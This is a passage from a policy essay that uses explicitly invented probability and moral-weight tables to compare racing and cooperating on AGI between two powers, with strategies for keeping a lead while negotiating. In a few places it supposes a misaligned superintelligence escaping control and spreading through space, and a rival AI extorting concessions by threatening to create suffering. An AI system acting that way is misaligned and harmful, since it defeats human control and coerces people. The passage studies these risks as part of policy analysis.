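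A supporter of racing would choose different inputs. The next table changes them one at a time and then together, again with invented numbers.

| Racing inputs | Good outcome | Adversarial maturity | Bad domination | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 27% | 29% | 14% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe 20% | 30% | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| Chance of dominance 80% | 32% | 10% | 28% | 30% |
| Chance of good use 80% | 35% | 29% | 6% | 30% |
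| All three changes | 56% | 11% | 13% | 20% |

With all three changes, good outcomes are more likely under racing than under cooperation (56% against 47%), and adversarial maturity is less likely (11% against 38%). The agreement would need about a 55% chance of lasting for cooperation to match racing on good outcomes.

No single change is enough. A more decisive lead cuts adversarial maturity sharply, but it also doubles the chance of bad domination. A decisive lead held by good actors gives about a 49% chance of a good outcome, even if the risk of catastrophe stays at 30%. The case for racing thus depends heavily on who will control the leading project and whether anyone can restrain them.

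### What the calculation leaves out

The inputs depend on one another. Someone who raises the chance of dominance to 80% should also consider raising the chance of catastrophe, because a more decisive lead gives B more reason to attack.

The calculation also takes B's behavior as given. A can decide on its own to race, but cooperation needs B's consent, so the figures for cooperation apply only once B has signed an agreement.

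A failed agreement might lead straight back to the original race. Suppose the agreement has a 40% chance of lasting, with a 5% risk of catastrophe while it does, and otherwise A and B race with the first set of odds. Good outcomes then rise to 54% and adversarial maturity falls to 18%, so trying to cooperate beats racing on both measures. This assumes A still has its lead when the race resumes. If B has used the agreement to catch up, the result could be closer to the original figures for cooperation.

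Small groups could also cause a catastrophe. Kreps and colleagues ask whether AGI's main effect might be to put destructive power within reach of many more people. If so, neither an American lead nor a treaty between A and B would be enough to prevent a catastrophe unless it also dealt with these groups.

Finally, each of the four outcomes can vary greatly in how good or bad it is. A settlement might leave both powers free and prosperous, or it might let each mistreat the people and digital minds inside its borders. Adversarial maturity might mean an expensive standoff or astronomical suffering.

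### How moral views change the weights

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about what A should do if their moral views differ. Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* distinguishes upside-focused views, which give most weight to achieving a very good future with vast numbers of flourishing people, from downside-focused views, which give most weight to preventing very bad futures, especially ones with astronomical suffering. For example, if 99% of an enormous population is very happy and 1% suffers terribly, someone with an upside-focused view may consider this close to the best possible future, while someone with a strongly downside-focused view considers it bad.

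The following weights, also invented, show how this could affect A's choice.

| Outcome | Upside-focused weight | Downside-focused weight |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 100 | 10 |
| Adversarial maturity | 20 | −100 |
| Bad domination | 10 | −20 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of probabilities, racing scores about 34 and cooperation 54 under the upside-focused view. Under the downside-focused view, racing scores about −30 and cooperation −34. Racing is slightly ahead there largely because catastrophe counts as neutral under this view and racing ends in catastrophe more often.

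That assumption is doubtful for loss of control. Gloor expects a misaligned superintelligence to spread through space, where it might create suffering minds as workers or in simulations, or fight other AI systems. If catastrophe scores below about −27 on the downside-focused scale, cooperation again does better. Nuclear war is different because it would set technology back, but Gloor thinks such disasters have roughly an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement. The survivors could face the same contest later, perhaps with worse values and relations between states.

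He also says that people with downside-focused views should not make extinction more likely. Many others care deeply about humanity's survival, and he thinks there are better ways, which people with different values can support, to reduce suffering. Careful AI development without an arms race is one of the policies he considers good from every perspective.

A partly successful race could be especially bad on a downside-focused view. If A's AI shared human values and B's did not, B's AI could extort concessions from A's by threatening to create suffering.

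The first set of probabilities favours cooperation, whatever the exact weights, on any view that ranks good outcomes first and catastrophe below adversarial maturity, as Karnofsky does with misaligned AI. With the inputs that favour racing, the choice depends on the weights. Someone with the upside-focused weights would race, but would switch to cooperation if they scored catastrophe below about −102, which is roughly as bad as a good outcome is good.

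### Keeping a lead while offering terms

A has options between an all-out race and giving up its lead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies should move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He supported safety research, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. The think tank IFP likewise wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, while the government works with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepares ways to verify them. IFP says this creates "option value" for cooperation.

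An offer to negotiate can be worth making even if B will probably refuse. With the first set of probabilities, suppose that A loses some of its lead by stopping to negotiate, so that the chance of a good outcome falls from 27% to 24% if B refuses. If B accepts, the chance is 47%. The offer raises the overall chance of a good outcome if B has more than about an 11% chance of accepting.

A could also keep its advantage in chips during the agreement, in case it fails. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the agreement again has a 40% chance of lasting. If it fails, A has a 30% chance of gaining dominance. If A does gain it, A has a 60% chance of using it well, because some of the checks it accepted during the talks survive. If nobody dominates, the chance of a settlement is 25%. These invented inputs give a 49% chance of a good outcome, 25% of adversarial maturity, 6% of bad domination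 and 20% of catastrophe. The mixed strategy has a slightly higher chance of a good outcome than cooperation and a lower chance of adversarial maturity than racing.

The result depends on how B reacts to A's lead. If B sees the talks as a way to keep it weak, and the agreement's chance of lasting drops from 40% to 20%, the chance of a good outcome falls to 39% and the chance of adversarial maturity rises to 34%. The mixed strategy would then produce fewer good outcomes than plain cooperation and more adversarial maturity than racing. It produces more good outcomes than plain cooperation only if the agreement has at least a 36% chance of lasting, so it loses that advantage if A frightens B more than a little.

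A's lead in hardware may grow over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a projection cited by Anthropic that Huawei's total computing capacity will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, half the figure for 2026. If the projection is right, A could spend several months negotiating without losing its lead. But B could make the same projection and conclude that it should sign an agreement quickly, or attack before the gap widens.

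A can also take steps that help whether or not B accepts. Rendall and colleagues suggest that A fund alignment research and share the results, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Gloor also suggests that developers could use a lead to first build an AI with limited effects on the world, to increase stability and prevent arms races, and decide later which human values to give a more powerful system. A could invite B to inspect this AI and help decide what it may do. That would give B some protection if A later changed its mind, as long as A could not secretly replace the AI.
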